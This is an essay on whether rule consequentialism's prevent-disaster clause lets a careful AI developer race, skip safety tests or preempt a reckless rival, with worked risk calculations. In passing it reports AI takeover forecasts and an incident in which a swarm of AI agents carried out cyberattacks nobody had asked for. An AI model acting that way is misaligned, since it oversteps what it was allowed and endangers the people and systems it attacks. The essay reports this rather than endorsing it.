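# Does a reckless rival allow a careful AI developer to break its safety rules? The prevent-disaster clause in rule consequentialism

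## Rule consequentialism and the choice facing a careful AI developer

Consequentialist moral theories assess things solely by how good their consequences are, but they differ over which things to assess. Act consequentialists assess individual acts, and hold that an act is wrong if and only if some available alternative would have had better results. Rule consequentialists assess rules, and hold that an act is wrong if and only if it breaks the rules whose general acceptance has the greatest expected value. Rule consequentialism goes back at least to 1712, when the philosopher George Berkeley argued that we should frame moral rules for the good of mankind, but shape our everyday conduct by the rules themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) opens with the passage in which he makes this argument.

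Most of the current debate about rule consequentialism concerns the version in Hooker's *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000). The theory selects a set of rules, called the ideal code. Hooker's code includes a prevent-disaster clause, which overrides the other rules when following them would lead to disaster. An AI company with a careless competitor may find this clause attractive. If the competitor's system could cause a catastrophe, the clause might permit the company to break its own safety rules to finish first or to stop the competitor. Whether the theory allows this depends on how it selects rules.

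### A theft that does slightly more good than harm

Suppose that a woman could take fifty dollars from a rich colleague's desk and give it to a neighbour who cannot pay a heating bill. Nobody will ever find out, and the neighbour will gain a little more than the colleague loses. An act consequentialist has to conclude that she may take the money, and in fact that she must, because leaving it would have worse results. Hooker (2020) points out in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics* that maximising act consequentialism requires nearly every act it permits.

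A rule consequentialist asks what would happen if people generally accepted a rule that allowed theft whenever the thief expected slightly better results. Hooker thinks such a rule would do badly. People often lack the information to predict results, miscalculate when in a hurry, and tend to underrate the harm to others from acts that benefit themselves. Nearly everyone knows this about everyone else, so if people knew that others accepted the rule, they would devote much of their attention and resources to guarding their property and would rarely risk long-term cooperation. A plain ban on stealing avoids these losses. The theft is therefore wrong, even though it would have done slightly more good than harm.

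Philosophers disagree about how far trust would break down. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists D. H. Hodgson, John Hospers and John Harsanyi among those who argued that it would, and Peter Singer and David Lewis among those who argued that it would not. The same dispute applies to AI developers, who also have to guess what their competitors will do.

Almost all act consequentialists accept the points about ignorance, bias and trust, and they advise people to follow simple rules such as "don't steal" in daily life rather than calculate. But they do not think these rules determine which acts are wrong. An act consequentialist would advise the woman to live by the ban on stealing but, if the sums come out as described, would still hold that she acted wrongly when she left the money alone. Hooker finds it very hard to believe that someone can follow exactly the procedure a theory recommends and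 still do wrong by that theory. For a rule consequentialist, the rules that people should live by also determine which acts are wrong.

### The parts of Hooker's formula

Hooker's theory estimates, for each possible moral code, how well people's lives would go if nearly everybody in each new generation grew up accepting it. The estimate gives some extra weight to those who are worst off and subtracts the costs of getting the code accepted. The code with the best estimate is the ideal code, and whatever it forbids is wrong. If several codes tie for first place, the one closest to conventional morality is the ideal code. *Ideal Code, Real World*, a review of Hooker's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, quotes his statement of the theory in full.

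The estimate is an *expected value*, calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the products. In Hooker's example, an act has a 40% chance of an outcome worth +5 and a 60% chance of an outcome worth −3, so its expected value is 2 − 1.8 = 0.2. Rule consequentialists apply the same calculation to whole codes. The probabilities must be reasonable given the available evidence, so a person's sincere conviction cannot raise a code's expected value. A developer's private estimate of the danger from a competitor also plays no part at this stage, because rule consequentialists are comparing codes, not the developer's options.

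A person who has *internalised* a rule against stealing is disposed not to steal, feels guilty about stealing and resents it in others. She may still misapply the rule or give in to temptation, so foreseeable misuse counts against a code. A rule that would work well if everyone were perfectly honest can therefore be a worse choice than a cruder one.

The formula refers to the *overwhelming majority* of people, which Hooker sets at 90%. If everyone accepted and obeyed the code, nobody would need rules about punishment or about dealing with people who have no scruples. Teaching such rules takes effort, so a code chosen for that world would leave them out. Hooker and Fletcher (2008), in *Variable versus Fixed-Rate Rule-Utilitarianism*, defend 90% as a compromise that is high enough for the rules to still be rules for the whole of society and low enough for wrongdoers to remain a serious problem.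 They admit that these considerations do not force the choice of 90% over some nearby number. Because the ideal code is chosen for a society that still has wrongdoers, it has to include guidance for dealing with reckless people, and a rule consequentialist cannot dismiss a reckless AI competitor as a problem that would not arise if everyone behaved.

The philosopher Holly Smith pointed out in 2010, however, that the results of 90% acceptance depend on what the other 10% believe and do. Enforcement matters far more if their rules constantly clash with the majority's than if the rules are similar and conflict is rare. A careless tenth of the population does limited damage through theft, but when one careless developer could cause a catastrophe with a technology, the minority's behaviour might outweigh everything else in the calculation.

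Hooker specifies *each new generation* because he wants to count the effort of teaching a code to children who have no moral code yet, but not the effort of talking adults out of the one they have. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a society that raised its members to believe that women should be subservient to men. The effort of dislodging that belief should not count against a non-sexist code, because the belief was never justified. By the same reasoning, the effort of persuading today's AI companies to stop racing one another would not count against a code that forbids racing.

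The last part, *some priority for the worst off*, gives more weight to gains for people whose lives are going badly. If 10,000 people are at a welfare level of 1 and 100,000 are at a level of 10, total welfare is 1,010,000. An alternative that puts the first group at 8 and the second at 9 has a lower total of 980,000. But if the smaller group's welfare counts five times as much, the totals become 1,050,000 and 1,300,000, and the alternative is better. Hooker adopts the priority with some hesitation, because it moves the theory away from strict impartiality. It makes little difference in the AI case, where the feared disaster would affect nearly everyone.

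### Why simpler codes tend to win

Internalisation costs are the costs of teaching a code and getting people to accept it. They rise with the number of rules, with their complexity, and with how much they ask people to give up for strangers. They also recur, as Hooker and Fletcher note, because each generation of infants starts out about as selfish as the last. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares a simple, undemanding code A with a more complicated and demanding code B:

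| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value once people accept it | n | n + 5 |
| Cost of getting it internalised | −1 | −7 |
| Net expected value | n − 1 | n + 5 − 7 = n − 2 |

Code B does more good once people have accepted it, but it is one unit worse overall because its extra benefits of 5 come with extra costs of 6. These figures are only illustrative, and no one has measured such costs for a real moral code. They show how a rule consequentialist can reject an exception even if it would improve outcomes in the cases it covers.

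An exception for reckless competitors would be short and easy to learn, so teaching it might take little effort. The harm would come mostly from misuse and lost trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes the general point, using theft as its example, that each added exception gives people another opportunity to convince themselves that it applies to them, and gives everyone else a reason to feel less secure. Rule consequentialists use this point to answer the collapse objection, which is that a theory with enough exceptions will require the same acts as act consequentialism.

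### The careful developer and the reckless rival

A hypothetical company is building very capable AI and has published safety rules. It tests each model for dangerous abilities and delays any model whose safeguards don't yet work. The rules slow the company down and cost it money. A rival close behind is building similar AI without comparable safeguards. The company has reason to think that the rival's system could cause a catastrophe, and has not managed to persuade the rival to change course.

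A careful developer may be tempted to respond to a reckless rival in three ways. It could race, speeding up dangerous work because it thinks the world would be better off if it won than if the rival did. It could cut safety steps, such as a round of testing, to keep up. Or it could preempt, which means trying to stop the rival from building its system at all, by means ranging from pressing a government to intervene to sabotage. Hooker developed his theory for ordinary moral life, and applying it to AI companies is this report's extension, not a view he has published.

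Public safety rules of this kind exist. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported in September that six AI companies had signed a voluntary agreement with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It is much harder to say which real company is the careful developer and which is the reckless rival. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, describes his company's strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which good safety practices put pressure on other companies to match them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He also rejects a pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, which is similar to the case for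 racing.

Others see the same company as the reckless one. In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center for AI Safety announced on November 18 that it had joined the signatories of *The MisAnthropic Statement*, who accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning of its dangers. The imagined case stipulates which developer is careful and which is reckless. Real developers apply these labels to themselves and to one another and can get them wrong, so a moral code for real people has to take those mistakes into account.

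In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay from September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors, which could let progress outrun anyone's ability to control it. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, went further in a November lecture recorded in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026). He spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", by which he meant that AI systems would be in charge and people would be unable to stop them. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year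 at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reported his figure for the coming year. These are the judgments of individuals, and no one can check them against a record of past takeovers, but they are serious enough that a developer who appeals to disaster is not obviously exaggerating.

Agreement about the danger has not removed the pressure to compete. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's AI business and xAI all backed a slowdown in September, but none of the companies wants to slow down alone. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, the security specialist Connor Martin described their position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by not holding back, whatever the others do, although all would gain if everyone held back.

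### What the theory has to settle

The rival's bad behaviour does not by itself release the careful developer from its safety rules. Hooker and Fletcher distinguish rules that people should follow whatever others do, such as the ban on killing innocent people, from rules that may lapse when others reject them. Derek Parfit, another defender of rule consequentialism, suggested that under the best code, people should not make sacrifices that do no good. Some safety measures might lapse on that ground. For example, a delay meant only to let every company catch up on safety research may achieve nothing if the rival keeps going. But a test that catches a dangerous fault in the developer's own model protects people even if the rival tests nothing. To justify dropping that test, the developer needs a reason strong enough to override a rule that still does good, and the prevent-disaster clause is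 the obvious candidate.

Does the rival's conduct trigger the prevent-disaster clause? If it does, the developer would be breaking rules whenever its own forecast favoured doing so. Has rule consequentialism then given up what made it different from act consequentialism?

Philosophical argument can clarify both questions but cannot settle them, because the answers depend on forecasts. An act consequentialist must predict what this developer's racing would do, while a rule consequentialist must predict what would happen if people generally accepted that a reckless rival entitles them to race. Hooker assumes that at least the basic moral rules are the same for everyone, so the careful developer cannot claim a permission for itself alone. Any developer that sincerely believed its rivals were reckless could use the same permission, including the rival and developers whose belief was convenient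 and false.

There are reasons to expect trouble from this. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes how a company that cuts safety spending improves its expected place in the race at the others' expense, which gives them an incentive to cut their own. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) makes a closely related argument about companies that might mistreat emulated human minds because their competitors would do worse. It argues that if every company acted on that rationale, together they would create the competition that each cited as its excuse. The paper is not about rule consequentialism, but an argument with the same structure applies here. Fear of losing may also distort judgment about how much danger is acceptable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that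 officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were lagging behind a rival.

None of this proves that the exception would do badly on balance. If careful developers nearly always identified reckless ones correctly, and nearly always made the world safer by beating them, a code with the exception might have better consequences than a code without it. Some philosophers object to rule consequentialism because it makes the justification of moral rules depend on facts like these. They hold that at least some moral rules are justified necessarily, whatever the facts about human nature or circumstances. A rule consequentialist accepts the dependence, and so has to find out how developers would behave. Nobody can observe a world in which all of them accept the exception, but some of the relevant behaviour can be studied on a small scale. In *Falling Behind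 Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), for instance, participants considered their opponent's previous choice when deciding whether to develop safely, and those who were behind in the race leaned more towards the unsafe option.

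## What the prevent-disaster clause says and when it applies

An old objection to rule consequentialism is that its followers would be "rule-worshipers", people who stick to a rule even when doing so will obviously be disastrous. If the ideal code banned all lying, someone who had internalised it would refuse to tell a single lie to save a city, which would be a strange result for a theory that ranks codes by their consequences.

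Rule consequentialists reply that the ideal code also has a rule requiring people to prevent disaster, even if they must break other rules to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia credits this reply to Richard Brandt, citing two essays from 1988 and 1989. Hooker's version of the clause, in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), says that people should break other rules when this is necessary to prevent a disaster. He returned to the clause in a 2005 reply to critics and again in 2020. *Reasons for Rule Consequentialists* (Woodard 2022) quotes his 2020 warning against confusing an overriding commitment to prevent disasters with an overriding commitment to maximise the good.

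Hooker defends the clause as he would any other rule, by arguing that a code with it would do better than a code without it. Woodard counts this as a strength, because other theories that sometimes let people break a rule to prevent harm offer no similar explanation for the exception. Part of the explanation must be that disasters are rare. If people hardly ever have to choose between keeping a promise and preventing a catastrophe, an exception for those occasions does little to reduce trust. But a developer with a reckless rival may think it faces such a choice every day.

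### How bad the outcome has to be

For Hooker, how large a disaster must be to justify breaking a rule depends on the rule. A small disaster can justify breaking a small promise, but it takes a larger one to justify stealing and a much larger one to justify seriously injuring innocent people. *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions* (Woollard, 2022) shows why a single standard would fail. If one death never counted as a disaster, nobody would be allowed to break a promise to save a life, and if one death always counted, a person would be allowed to cut off someone's legs to save someone else's life. Neither code would be likely to have the best consequences.

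She therefore defines a disaster relative to a prohibition and a situation. For example, an outcome is a disaster relative to the ban on lying in a given situation if and only if the ideal code would permit people in that situation to lie to avoid it. So one death can be a disaster relative to one rule but not relative to another.

The clause permits people to break rules to prevent disasters, and a disaster is whatever the code permits people to break rules to prevent. For Woollard, the consequences of people accepting one version of the clause or another explain this permission, so the account is not circular, as it would be if the word "disaster" were supposed to explain it. This means nobody can conclude that the rules no longer apply just because the word fits a predicted catastrophe.

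Woollard contrasts Hooker's clause with an "escape clause", which would let people set the ideal code aside when it gave a plainly wrong answer. If nobody could be brought to care about people in the far future without enormous sacrifices, the ideal code might have no rule protecting them, and an escape clause would let someone protect them anyway. An escape clause would need a definition of disaster that did not depend on the code. Hooker's clause is one of the code's own rules, so a developer that invokes it is still following the code and has to accept whatever limits on the clause would have the best results.

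### Kahn's Londoners and the search for an exact line

Critics also complain that "disaster" is vague, because in borderline cases nothing settles whether the word applies. *Rule consequentialism and disasters* (Kahn 2013) defends rule consequentialism against this complaint, which it states through a series of cases that Woollard quotes. In the first case, John can stop a demon from torturing 8,000,000 Londoners for a year, but only by lying to a woman named Harriet. John should obviously lie. He should also lie if the number is 7,999,999, and subtracting one more person never seems to make a difference. But Kahn expects that repeated subtraction will eventually reach a number too low to count as a disaster. A rule consequentialist then has to explain why a near disaster does not also justify the lie.

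Kahn draws an exact line. He says a situation counts as a disaster if and only if letting everyone break the rule, when there is no other way to prevent the harm, has a greater net value (benefits minus costs) than not letting them. If he is right, there should be some number *n* such that John may lie to save *n* Londoners but not to save *n* − 1.

Woollard thinks the example needs repair. Preventing a year of torture for a single Londoner is enough to justify an ordinary lie, both on Hooker's view and by common sense, so no number in the series is too low. Kahn could fix this by supposing that John has to cut off Harriet's finger instead. One Londoner might then be too few and 8,000,000 would surely be enough, so the question would be where between them the line falls.

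Woollard's main objection is that Kahn's version of rule consequentialism leaves out internalisation costs, or what it would take to get people to accept the rules. He asks only which rules would have the best consequences if everyone already accepted them. If a code drew exact lines, people would have to learn a separate number for each combination of rule, sacrifice and context. They would also have to see a massive moral difference between saving *n* people and saving *n* − 1, although the two cases are almost identical. Woollard compares this to teaching people that pain matters differently on Tuesdays. They would want to know what was special about Tuesdays, and being told that the rule belongs to the best code would not satisfy them.

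She is not certain that a rule consequentialist may argue this way. The theory derives moral judgements from the ideal code, so it cannot rely on moral judgements about what is arbitrary to select that code. She suggests treating the problem as one of coherence, since a code that gives weight to unexplained differences is less coherent and therefore harder to learn. If she is right, the ideal code leaves some cases in which breaking the rule is neither clearly permissible nor clearly forbidden, and people might respond to it with regret instead of blame. Hooker welcomes this kind of imprecision. In a note to *Rule-consequentialism and Internal Consistency* (2007), he wrote that his rule about aid is obviously vague, but that a less vague rule would be unlikely to apply plausibly to a wide enough range of situations.

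Woollard's argument is the stronger one in John's case, but her reasons may support a different conclusion for AI developers. She admits that exact lines are sometimes useful. The M3 motorway in England has a speed limit of 70 miles per hour, and although little changes at 71, a definite number helps drivers avoid dangerous speeds and makes penalties fairer. An exact number would not help in the torture case, because hardly anyone faces it and there is no large group of people who need a clear rule to resist the temptation to lie. AI developers are more like the drivers, because they face similar decisions repeatedly, they gain from deciding in their own favour, and it matters that the same standard binds all of them. A code might therefore give them sharper rules about when they may invoke disaster than it gives John. Woollard does not discuss this application, but it follows from her test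 of when the benefits of precision outweigh its drawbacks.

Both philosophers agree that the meaning of "disaster" depends on what the ideal code would permit, and that vagueness is no reason to prefer another moral theory. Their dispute matters less for AI than it first appears to, because human extinction is clearly a disaster. The doubtful points in a developer's case are how likely the catastrophe is and whether breaking a rule would prevent it, and Kahn takes both for granted in the series.

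### The reasons that remain when a rule gives way

Woodard asks what kind of consideration the clause adds to a decision. He imagines a series of cases in which you have promised to celebrate a friend's birthday but could prevent some harm by breaking the promise. The harm is tiny in the first case and grows until it is a disaster in the last. You should keep the promise at the start and break it at the end. One might suppose that the ideal code gives you a weak reason to help in the early cases, and that a separate, overriding reason to prevent disasters applies in the later ones.

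Woodard rejects this account because it would require one kind of reason to replace another at exactly the point where breaking the promise became the right thing to do. He finds it simpler to say that you have the same reason to prevent harm all along, and that it gets stronger as the harm grows. On his view, the prevent-disaster clause marks the cases in which this ordinary reason outweighs opposing reasons.

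Those other reasons still apply. In the last case of the series, you have a reason to keep your promise even though you ought to break it. Similarly, a developer that was justified in breaking a safety rule would still have a reason to follow as much of the rule as it could, because the danger the rule protected people from would remain. If skipping one test would be enough to prevent the disaster, the clause would not excuse the developer from the other tests.

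### What people may do and what they must do

The Stanford Encyclopedia's wording of the clause requires people to prevent disasters, which goes further than allowing them to break a rule to do so. Woollard separates permission from requirement with another version of the demon's threat, in which John can save one Londoner from a year of torture only by lying to Harriet and undergoing three months of torture himself. He may well be allowed to do this without being obliged to. The Londoner's torture is bad enough to justify a lie, so it is a disaster relative to the ban on lying, but not relative to a requirement that John submit to torture.

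Showing that a careful developer may break a safety rule therefore does not show that it must. A developer that keeps its rules and loses to the rival has not necessarily done wrong. The clause might also require the developer to do something, such as spend its own money on defences against the rival's system, without permitting it to break any rule.

Hooker saw early on that a requirement to prevent disasters could demand too much. The starvation of innocent people is a disaster, and a person with some money can often save a life by giving to an effective charity. There is always another life to save, so without a limit she would have to give until she was poor. Hooker thinks such a rule would take enormous effort to teach. The ideal code would instead require people to help those in greater need even when their sacrifices add up to a significant loss, counted over time rather than separately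 for each request. Someone who has given enough may refuse to give more. Hooker concedes that this can seem mean, but he sees no other way to set a limit.

Robert Noggle pointed out in 2009 that a fixed limit on required sacrifices has the troubling result of excusing people from easy rescues. In his example, Alice has already made all the sacrifices the limit requires when she comes across a child drowning in a shallow pond. Saving the child would only muddy her clothes, yet the limit allows her to walk past. In a case from Peter Unger, Bob, who is 70, has put nearly all his savings into an uninsured Bugatti. He can save a child from a runaway trolley by diverting it onto another track, where it will destroy the car. Most people think Bob must give up the car, though few think everyone must give their life savings to famine relief.

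Woollard concludes that Hooker should distinguish kinds of emergency instead of relying on one running total. In her view, people have a duty to contribute regularly to continuing needs and a separate duty to make large sacrifices in crises that involve them personally. Being nearby, having met the victim and being the only possible rescuer all count towards personal involvement. She picks these features partly because people can expect to face such cases rarely, if ever, so the duty does not take over anyone's life.

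A developer might claim to be the only company able to stop its reckless rival. If that were true, Woollard's account would support requiring the developer to sacrifice more of its own resources, as Bob sacrifices his own car. But weakening its safeguards exposes other people to danger, and a duty to make sacrifices does not permit the developer to impose them on others.

### When the disaster is human extinction

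Hooker allows one exception to his limit on self-sacrifice. Morality may require extreme self-sacrifice when it is the only way to achieve something comparable to "the saving of a significant proportion of humanity". An AI system that escaped human control could do harm on that scale. AI developers say they are worried about this kind of case, which Hooker set aside as truly exceptional.

Kaczmarek (2017), in *How Much is Rule-Consequentialism Really Willing to Give Up*, argues that Hooker's usual way of limiting the clause fails for existential risks, which threaten human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Hooker relies on the high cost of teaching everyone a demanding rule. A calculation in Kaczmarek's notes indicates what that cost has to compete with. Suppose that the future could contain 10<sup>16</sup> human lives of normal length. Reducing the probability of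 extinction by 0.00001, or a thousandth of a percentage point, would then save an expected

10<sup>16</sup> × 0.00001 = 10<sup>11</sup> lives,

which is 100 billion, many times the number of people now alive. Almost any cost of moral education looks small beside that.

The sum depends on counting people who will never exist if humanity dies out. Some philosophers see no moral reason to create a person just because the person would be happy, and Kaczmarek accepts that his argument as it stands will not persuade them. He offers them an alternative scenario in which humanity survives in a "broken world", where there are not enough resources to meet everyone's basic needs and each generation is worse off than the last.

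Kaczmarek thinks that removing lasting global harms such as hunger would also improve humanity's long-run chances, so the rule would tend to make people's lives better rather than require everyone to live in misery for the sake of the future. He calls this an indirect approach. For example, feeding and clothing a country's poorest people helps them immediately and may also make the region more stable, whereas sending inspectors to nuclear facilities deals with the risk of nuclear war directly.

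The philosopher Hilary Greaves raised the worry with Kaczmarek that faster development might bring dangerous technologies sooner. He replied using Nick Bostrom's distinction between a *state risk*, which grows with the time people are exposed to it, and a *step risk*, which depends on how they get from one stage to the next. Crossing a minefield is a step risk, and running twice as fast does not halve the danger. Kaczmarek thinks new technologies mostly pose step risks, and that a world without hunger would be better prepared for them even if they came earlier. He adds that we are badly placed to know how particular interventions will shape the far future. The distinction implies that speed by itself does not protect against a step risk, but it leaves open whether a careful developer should race, since it might matter a great deal who develops a technology first.

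A rule that told each person to work out the distant effects of every choice would be too complicated to teach, so Kaczmarek would have individuals learn a general rule in favour of reducing existential risk and leave the calculations to institutions. An AI company is an institution and can afford analysts, so difficulty is a weaker argument against giving it a complicated rule. But the company would be calculating whether it may do something that it already has a commercial reason to do, and better analysts would not remove that conflict of interest.

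### Two readings of the clause

Woollard and Woodard write about lies, promises and charity, not AI companies. The clause can be extended to a careful developer with a reckless rival in at least two ways. On the *broad reading*, the rival's recklessness is enough to trigger the clause, and the developer may do whatever it judges will lower the total risk.

Rule consequentialists' own writing gives the broad reading some support. Hooker's sliding scale requires a larger disaster to justify breaking a more important rule, but extinction is large enough to justify breaking any rule, so the scale provides no restraint when extinction is at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that the clause applies only when the difference in expected value is very much larger than act consequentialists would require. On Kaczmarek's figures, a developer could meet that standard by lowering the probability of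 extinction by a thousandth of a percentage point. A company that thought itself slightly more careful than its rival could then override nearly all its rules.

Nobody can measure a change in risk that small, and a company that raised the risk when it meant to lower it would do as much expected harm as it had hoped to do good. If a tiny reduction in risk, as judged by the developer itself, were enough to justify the exception, almost every developer could claim it almost all the time.

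On the *narrow reading*, the rival's recklessness is only evidence that a disaster may be coming. The clause permits the developer to break a rule only if four conditions hold:

1. The threatened harm is grave enough to justify breaking the particular rule at stake.
2. Breaking the rule would probably prevent the harm.
3. No less harmful means of preventing it exists.
4. The judgement that these things are so rests on evidence that others can check.

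The condition about gravity and most of the condition about means come from Hooker. In his version, people may break other rules only when this is necessary, and his exception for saving much of humanity applies only where self-sacrifice is the only way to do so. Kahn likewise writes of a "necessary means" of avoiding disasters. The narrow reading adds a ranking, which follows from the sliding scale, for cases in which every effective option breaks some rule. If John could stop the demon by lying, he would not need to cut off Harriet's finger.

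The texts give less support to the condition about probability. In Woollard's and Woodard's examples the lie or the broken promise is certain to work, and neither philosopher says how likely success has to be. Expected value already discounts acts that will probably fail, but the discount makes little difference when billions of lives are at stake. The requirement that the act would *probably* succeed is an inference from the bad effects of general acceptance, because if the clause applied to every slim chance, anyone who wanted an excuse to break a rule would have one. The requirement can also seem too strict, since a person who had a one-in-five chance of saving a city by telling a lie should surely tell it. A defender of the narrow reading can answer that the required probability, like the required harm, rises with the importance of the rule. Telling a lie might require only a fair chance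 of success, while breaking a rule that protects the public from a dangerous product would require better odds.

Hooker's texts do not contain the condition about checkable evidence. One reason for it is that people are tempted to stretch exceptions in their own favour. Another is that a moral code should be suitable for public knowledge, a requirement that the Stanford Encyclopedia says rule consequentialists have championed. If everybody knew that developers could drop their safety rules because of a private forecast, the published rules would reassure nobody. Requiring evidence that outsiders could examine would restore some of that assurance and make it harder for a company to fool itself.

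Someone who sees a child drowning does not need anyone to check her evidence, and a developer's best evidence about its rival might be confidential. The condition is easier to accept if it requires only that others could check the evidence, perhaps afterwards or in private, as a regulator might. It also makes more sense for a company, which has staff, time and a financial interest in the answer, than for a bystander with seconds to act. But it could still sometimes stop a developer from preventing a real disaster. A rule consequentialist has to weigh those disasters against the false alarms that the condition would prevent, so whether it belongs in the ideal code depends partly on how often developers would misjudge their rivals.

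### Why the rival's wrongdoing is not enough

John is permitted to lie because the lie would prevent the suffering that the demon threatens to inflict on the Londoners, not because the demon is wicked. If a failing dam threatened as many people with equal suffering, and a lie would get them to safety, John could lie for the same reason.

In one of Hooker's examples, other people do behave badly. Ten people fall from a ship, and each of the ten people left on deck could easily throw one lifejacket. One of them throws his and then notices that the other nine are doing nothing. The clause gives him a reason to throw more, because people will otherwise drown. He would have the same reason if the other nine had wanted to help but had no lifejackets, because the same people would still be in the water.

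A rival's recklessness does not by itself settle whether any of the four conditions is met. A careless company with a weak model may threaten very little. Breaking the developer's own rules might not help, since a rival that loses the race may still finish its system later. A government might intervene if someone warned it. And a competitor's accusation is not evidence that others can check, although the rival's test results might be. If the rival has skipped tests, the developer can fairly infer that a dangerous fault is more likely to go unnoticed, which makes a disaster more likely. But the developer would still have to show that breaking its own rule would probably prevent that disaster.

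## Racing, cutting safety steps and preempting, tested against the clause

### The rule each act breaks

Racing, cutting safety steps and preempting break different rules, so on Hooker's sliding scale a threat grave enough to excuse breaking one rule might not excuse breaking another.

A developer that races has less time to find faults in its own system, and the people those faults could kill have not agreed to the danger. Racing therefore breaks a rule against exposing others to serious harm. No workable code could forbid all such exposure, since even ordinary driving endangers pedestrians. But nearly everyone benefits from roads, and each driver adds very little danger. A code would have to be much stricter with a company that created a risk of mass death. To override the rule, the company would need to avert a harm at least as grave as the one it risked. Human extinction is grave enough,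 but racing might also cause it. Because the harm is equally grave on both sides, the sliding scale cannot determine whether the developer may race. The answer depends on how likely racing is to prevent extinction and how likely it is to cause it.

Cutting safety steps breaks the same rule, and if the company has published its safety rules, it may also break a promise. The promise is much easier to override than the rule. Woollard notes that Hooker counts a single death as enough of a disaster to justify a soldier deserting his post, so a threat to all of humanity could certainly justify breaking a company's pledge. But other people may have relied on the pledge. For example, a legislature might have put off a testing law because the company had promised to test. The legislature can respond if the company announces that it is dropping the test, but dropping it quietly also deceives everyone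 who still believes the pledge.

Which rules preempting a rival breaks, if any, depends on how the developer does it. A developer that gives a government honest evidence about its rival breaks none, so it doesn't need the clause. One that misleads the rival or the government breaks the ban on lying. Sabotage damages property and may endanger bystanders, and an attack that could injure or kill people breaks the rules that can be overridden only to prevent the largest disasters.

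### What racing does to the total risk

An invented example shows how the probabilities work. Suppose that the chance of catastrophe is 5% if the careful developer finishes first and 20% if the rival does. If the developer keeps its rules, it finishes first 30% of the time, so the total risk is

0.30 × 5% + 0.70 × 20% = 15.5%.

Racing would let the developer finish first 60% of the time, but haste would raise its own risk to 10%. The total would fall to 14%. But if the rival sees the developer speeding up and cuts corners in response, raising the rival's risk from 20% to 25%, the total would be 16%, which is worse than if the developer had kept its rules.

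| | Chance the developer is first | Risk if the developer is first | Risk if the rival is first | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps its rules | 30% | 5% | 20% | 15.5% |
| Developer races, rival does not react | 60% | 10% | 20% | 14% |
| Developer races, rival cuts corners | 60% | 10% | 25% | 16% |

Racing puts the developer in the rival's place in 30% of cases, which lowers the total risk by 4.5 percentage points. The developer's extra haste adds back 3 points, leaving a reduction of 1.5. The rival's reaction then adds 2 points, so racing raises the total by 0.5 points overall. Racing lowers the total only if it raises the rival's own risk by less than 3.75 points, and the developer would have to predict the rival's reaction before it raced.

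The result also depends on how accurately the developer estimates its own risk and the rival's. Suppose it has underestimated its own risk by 2.5 percentage points, whether or not it races, and overestimated the rival's by the same amount. The total risk is then 14.5% in both cases, even if the rival does not react, and any larger error makes racing the worse choice. Estimates of the risk of catastrophe from AI are far too inaccurate to rule out an error of that size.

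The example also assumes that only the first system matters. If the loser finishes its own system soon after, and that system is just as dangerous as if it had come first, winning hasn't removed the danger. Suppose both systems get built either way and their risks are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 24% if the developer keeps its rules (1 − 0.95 × 0.80) and 28% if it races (1 − 0.90 × 0.80), because racing only makes the developer's own system more dangerous. A developer that races to prevent a disaster therefore needs to explain what it will do with its lead.

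Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the risks of their work, made a similar point in TIME in 2023. She compared AI developers to a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One person knows that sprinting might drown everybody but thinks, "I bet I can sprint more carefully than Bob". Grace says that whether sprinting makes sense depends on, among other things, how much safer it is to go slower, how bad it is to come second, and how others respond. She concludes that an individual's best option could be to move slowly, even if nobody else has agreed to.

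The same arithmetic applies to a single safety step. Suppose that skipping one test would raise the developer's own risk from 5% to 6%. Skipping it would make up for that added risk only if it also raised the developer's chance of finishing first from 30% to a little over 32%. A six-month test might delay the developer enough to make that difference, but a test that takes an afternoon would not. So even a developer with a good case for hurrying would have to justify each step it dropped.

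Under the broad reading, the developer may race if it believes that racing would cut the risk of disaster from 15.5% to 14%. The narrow reading forbids this, because it requires that breaking the rule would probably prevent the disaster, and most of the risk would remain. That may seem callous, since a 1.5-point reduction would save an expected 120 million of the eight billion people alive. I think the probability condition would be hard to defend if the developer could be sure of the reduction. But it cannot be sure, because modest errors in its estimates about itself or the rival would cancel the whole gain.

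### Risking lives without asking

In the example, racing raises the chance that the developer's own system causes the catastrophe from 1.5% to 6%. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the mathematician Olle Häggström considers whether a company may impose such a risk on everyone. He imagines a taxi driver who reaches a canal bridge as it starts to lift and asks the family in the back whether he should try to jump it. Jumping would save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing everybody in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström thinks AI companies have even more reason to hold back. Their products could do far more good than saving five minutes, but they could also kill eight billion people. Nobody has a reliable estimate of that probability, and the companies have not asked for permission.

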